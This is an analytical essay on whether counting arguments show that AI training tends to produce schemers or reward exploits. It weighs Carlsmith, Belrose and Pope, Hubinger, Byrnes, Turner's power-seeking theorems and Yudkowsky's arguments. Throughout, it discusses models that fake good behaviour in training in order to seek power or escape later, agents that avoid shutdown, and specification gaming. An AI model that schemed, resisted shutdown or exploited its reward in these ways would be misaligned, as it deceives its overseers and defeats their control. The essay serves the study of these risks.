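Carlsmith does find what he calls the hazy counting argument persuasive. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid it. The many goals that could lead to scheming make it more plausible than a hypothesis that requires one odd goal, such as a model doing well in training so that its developers get raises. He admits that this version of the argument is unprincipled and informal. Taking other considerations into account, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a model trained with ordinary methods on long real-world tasks, if it is goal-directed, somewhat better than human, and understands its situation.

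### The overfitting parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope responded with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay for the AI Optimists blog. A neural network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on that data. So more of the networks that fit the training data overfit than generalize. By the counting argument's logic, training should therefore produce a network that overfits, but in practice it usually doesn't.

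Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. Each number can take 10,000 values, so there are 100 million possible problems, with 19,999 possible sums. The network trains on 992 of these problems and could give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the rest. That means 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training problems perfectly, a number with about 430 million digits. Only one of these functions always adds correctly, and only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of them gets at least half of the remaining problems right. Networks trained on this task still learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

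The parody also predicts that wider networks, which can express more functions, should do worse on new data, but they usually do better. Networks that fit the training data but fail on new data can be found. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained such networks. They fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing would score 50 percent. Ordinary training produced a network with parameters close to theirs that scored 98.5 percent.

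Belrose and Pope think counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which runs into Bertrand's paradox and similar problems. They think the principle seems reliable for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. A falling die can take any orientation, and if it were equally likely to come to rest in any of them, dice would often balance on their corners.

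Belrose and Pope also consider Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to whatever is more basic in the order of explanation. This could justify counting goals if an AI system had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained the rest of its behavior. They think it more likely that a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people summarize these habits as goals. For example, a frog that snaps at flies would eat just as well if it were snapping at small black dots, and they see no further fact about which of the two it is really aiming at. If they are right, it is unclear how many goals there are to count. Belrose later explained that this argument was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference, and that the first objection is enough.

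The parody undermines the strict argument by showing that the behavior of a huge majority of functions can be a very poor guide to what training finds. It doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's own estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. For that estimate, they rely on brief remarks about inductive bias. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape.

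### Counting programs and parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had given a talk presenting a counting argument for scheming, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but denied having done so. In his view, a valid argument counts the algorithms or parameter settings that produce each function. For example, many programs draw the same straight line, because anyone can take the shortest one and add code that does nothing.

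Suppose programs are 100 bits long. If drawing the line takes 20 specific bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs draw it. Only 2^50 programs draw a wiggly curve that takes 50 specific bits. Even if a million such curves pass through the same points, only about 2^70 programs draw them, roughly a thousandth of the number that draw the line. Most programs that fit the points therefore draw the line, and the parody fails. The experiments on how often training finds each function also support this, since counting parameter settings predicted the results and counting functions did not.

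Schemers could still be the majority under this way of counting. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes argued that the counting argument and the claim that schemers are simpler are two forms of the same argument. A schemer's program can leave its goal unspecified and use whatever bits happen to be in that place, while a helpful model's program needs the right bits there.

To see what this implies, suppose that giving a model one particular goal takes k bits and that the extra reasoning needed for scheming takes s bits, with everything else the same. If only one goal is acceptable, helpful models get a share of about 2^(−k) of the programs. Schemers need the right s bits but can have nearly any goal, so together they get about 2^(−s). The odds in favor of schemers are then

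2^(k − s).

If it takes k = 50 bits of information to pick out an acceptable goal and s = 20 bits to build a schemer's extra reasoning, schemers outnumber helpful models by about a billion to one. If s is 80 instead, helpful models outnumber schemers by the same margin. Which group is larger depends on which of these takes more information, so the huge variety of possible goals doesn't settle the matter.

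Carlsmith gives a rough upper estimate for k. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to label each one, so pointing to an average concept should take at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that simpler goals probably have a very small advantage. The saving is a tiny share of the model's capacity, but if training favors short programs as strongly as the calculation above assumes, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10^15.

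Neither Byrnes nor Carlsmith gives a number for s. Byrnes thinks that a powerful system would already be able to plan and deceive, so scheming would require little else. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against schemers if training favors fast solutions. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal.

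Real networks are not random programs, so even good estimates of k and s would not settle the question. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised this objection with Hubinger, who accepts that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do the count. Turner concluded that a valid version of the counting argument doesn't yet exist, and that people should drop any confidence in scheming they got from the invalid one.

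Researchers still seem far from being able to make this count. To apply Scherlis and Belrose's method for estimating volumes, they would need networks they already knew to be schemers and comparable networks they knew were not.

### What ignorance justifies

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that people who don't know what training favors still have to assign some probability to scheming. If all we know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he recently went golfing, even though the town has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses, we know more about his hobbies but little more about his taste in food.

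Similarly, he argued, the success of neural networks on new data shows that one guess based on counting was wrong, not that guessing this way was unreasonable. Critics who cite that success as evidence against scheming have to say what bias in training explains it and why the same bias would exclude schemers. A bias toward simplicity is an obvious candidate, but it may favor schemers. A schemer also generalizes in the ordinary sense, since it pursues the same long-term goal during training and afterward.

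The reply rebuts the parody, because networks that generalize well could still be schemers, so their success on test data is weak evidence about scheming either way. But the evidence against relying on numbers comes from more than one case. If Bob ignored the most numerous option every time he went out, we would stop using the number of restaurants to predict his dinner. Similarly, across a wide range of tasks, training has passed over an enormous majority of the functions that fit the data.

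The hazy argument also doesn't specify how much weight is "substantial". The probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91 percent if each restaurant is equally likely, but one third if each cuisine is. Similarly, the probability that a model is a schemer is nearly 100 percent if every goal that earns high reward is equally likely, but only 25 percent if each of Carlsmith's four kinds of model is. (His own estimate is also 25 percent, but it doesn't come from this calculation.) He rejects both extremes as too simple, but his argument has no rule for choosing a number between them. It gives a reason to investigate scheming rather than dismiss it, but little support for any specific probability.

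### The power-seeking theorems

In 2021, Turner and colleagues published theorems that define more precisely what is being counted. The theorems concern which choices are best under most reward functions for agents that maximize a reward.

In a small example, a robot can either switch itself off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and switching off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, a robot that maximizes reward stays on. This three-to-one majority doesn't depend on the sizes of the four rewards.

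Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries. If one choice leaves open all the options that another does, or equivalent copies of them, then at least as many reassignments of the rewards favor the first choice as favor the second. Keeping options open often means avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, so they described the results as being about power.

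Unlike most counting arguments, the theorems specify their measure, which gives equal weight to every way of reassigning the same rewards. But designers don't assign rewards at random. If they give the highest reward to switching off on request, the number of other assignments under which the robot would stay on doesn't affect what it does.

Turner himself has since cited the 2021 paper and a sequel as examples of irrelevant counting arguments. He now emphasizes that reward in machine learning is a tool for adjusting a network during training, and that a trained network need not try to maximize it. The mathematics still holds for agents that maximize their reward, but it doesn't establish whether training produces such agents or which rewards they would pursue.

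The theorems don't directly support the abundance claim either. They concern which choice is best as the reward function varies, whereas the abundance claim is about how many high-scoring behaviors are exploits under one fixed proxy objective. MIRI's argument about plans is closer to the theorems, since it also relies on resources being useful for many different ends.

### The space of possible minds

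The oldest of these arguments is about the variety of possible minds. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, a 2026 essay, Gyges traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In 2008, Yudkowsky considered all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. The claim that every such mind has a given property has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, and the claim that at least one mind has the property has as many chances to be true. This shows at most that strange minds are possible, not what share of possible minds are strange or how likely anyone is to build one.

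By 2013, Yudkowsky had written that a superintelligence with randomly generated goals would do nothing that people see as worthwhile, because it would be unlikely to end up with human values by chance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares of MIRI, goes further, claiming that the preferences of a mature AI would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained."

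Gyges compares this reasoning to a creationist argument that useful proteins could not have evolved because so few of the possible ones work. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than assembling them from scratch. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent similar, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy, however rare both are among all possible proteins. Developers likewise start with data that mostly comes from people and with systems much like the previous ones, rather than drawing minds at random, so Gyges thinks the right question is which minds they can reach from there.

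Besides counting possible preferences, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that developers can't predict which ones training will produce, according to the summary in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They compare this to how hard it would have been to predict from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream. The share of possible preferences that are good for humans matters a great deal if training gives developers so little control, but hardly matters if it gives them a lot.

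Barnett and colleagues argue that training gives developers a lot of control over what a network learns, because gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life. They think a better comparison for training than evolution is a person who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest, and who will very likely condemn it too.

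Barnett and colleagues also object to the counting itself. The book's online supplement claims that most goals related to role-playing, even friendly role-playing, would have bad results if an AI pursued them hard enough. They reply that most possible motives for bringing cookies to the office aren't generous, yet nobody suspects a coworker of poison without specific evidence. This shows that counting motives is a bad way to judge a familiar person. The analogy is less reassuring about AI systems, because people have long experience with coworkers and very little with systems as capable as the ones in the book.

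Belrose asked how anyone had established a non-arbitrary measure on the space of minds, and suggested that minds with similar training data might converge on similar values. Defenders answer that an exact measure is unnecessary, and argued in 2026 that friendly goals would be a tiny minority on almost any measure unless someone built very specific information into the measure. But selection can supply that information. Most genomes that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet natural selection has made legs common. Training on human writing also supplies a lot of information about what people want, though how much of it shapes an AI system's goals, rather than its knowledge, is still disputed.

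A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gave an example from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. An astronomical number of stranger rules would also have fit those episodes, but the agent didn't learn any of them. The problem came from one simple alternative to the intended goal, which suggests that a few simple alternatives may matter more than a vast number of complicated ones.

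### Which objections apply to exploits

| Objection | Counts of schemers | Counts of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| The argument doesn't state a measure | Applies | Applies, but researchers can choose one and estimate the share |
| Counting functions wrongly predicts overfitting | Applies | Applies to untested cases, but not to a score that rewards the wrong thing |
| AI systems may not have definite goals | Applies | Doesn't apply |
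| Scheming may not pay, or may need costly reasoning | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Training starts from human data | Applies | Applies where people rarely use the exploit |

The lack of a measure weakens the abundance claim less than it weakens the counting argument for scheming, because judges can observe exploits and pick them out of a sample of high scorers. Judges who saw how a thousand high-scoring models behaved in training could not tell whether none or all of them were schemers, because a schemer's good behavior in training looks the same as any other model's. They would have to examine the models' internal workings or find a situation in which schemers would behave differently from other models.

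The overfitting parody applies to some exploits and not others. A patch that passes every test but fails on other inputs is ordinary overfitting. In that case the parody gives a real reason to doubt that training will find the most numerous solutions, and the fact that language models' patches are mostly correct supports that doubt. But the CoastRunners agent circled the lagoon because the game's score rewarded it for doing so, not because it failed on unseen data. An agent that generalized perfectly from that score would look for similar loops on new courses. So when the proxy is wrong, generalizing well can spread the exploit instead of preventing it.

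The objection to definite goals doesn't apply to exploits, because we can see that a robot arm has flipped a block instead of stacking it without deciding whether the arm wants anything. Belrose and Pope use an exploit to argue against scheming. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program selects the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, they expect it to select something like endlessly cleaning the operating room and never performing the surgery. This is a reasonable example of their point that strong optimization toward a simple inner objective need not produce a schemer, but it is also an example of best-of-n selection choosing an exploit.

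Exploits don't depend on the other requirements for scheming either. A schemer needs long-term goals, an understanding of its own training and a plan that can succeed much later. The robot arm needed none of these to flip the block.

Critics of all these arguments say that counting neglects the power of selection. Selection works for cars because engineers test for what they want, a car that runs. Training an AI system selects for a proxy objective, so it removes exploits only if they score lower than intended solutions. The objection is stronger for systems that start by imitating people who rarely use such exploits.

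### Whether support for one argument supports the other

Finding that most high-scoring behaviors are exploits would not make scheming much more likely. In Carlsmith's classification, a model that wants reward as an end in itself would use exploits, and so would a schemer trying to score as high as it can. Exploits are therefore poor evidence of which one training has produced, and a simpler system may use them without either motive.

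A model that did honest work throughout training in order to gain power later would count as an intended solution if judges considered only its behavior on the task. So every high-scoring model could be a schemer even if none used an exploit. Showing that scheming is a bad strategy also would not reduce the number of exploits.

The main connection between the arguments is their last step, an inference from what is most numerous to what training finds. Prophet's success in finding correct patches weakens any argument that goes directly from a majority to a prediction, including the strict argument for scheming. Evidence that training favors solutions occupying more of parameter space would fix that step in both arguments, but each would still need its own count.
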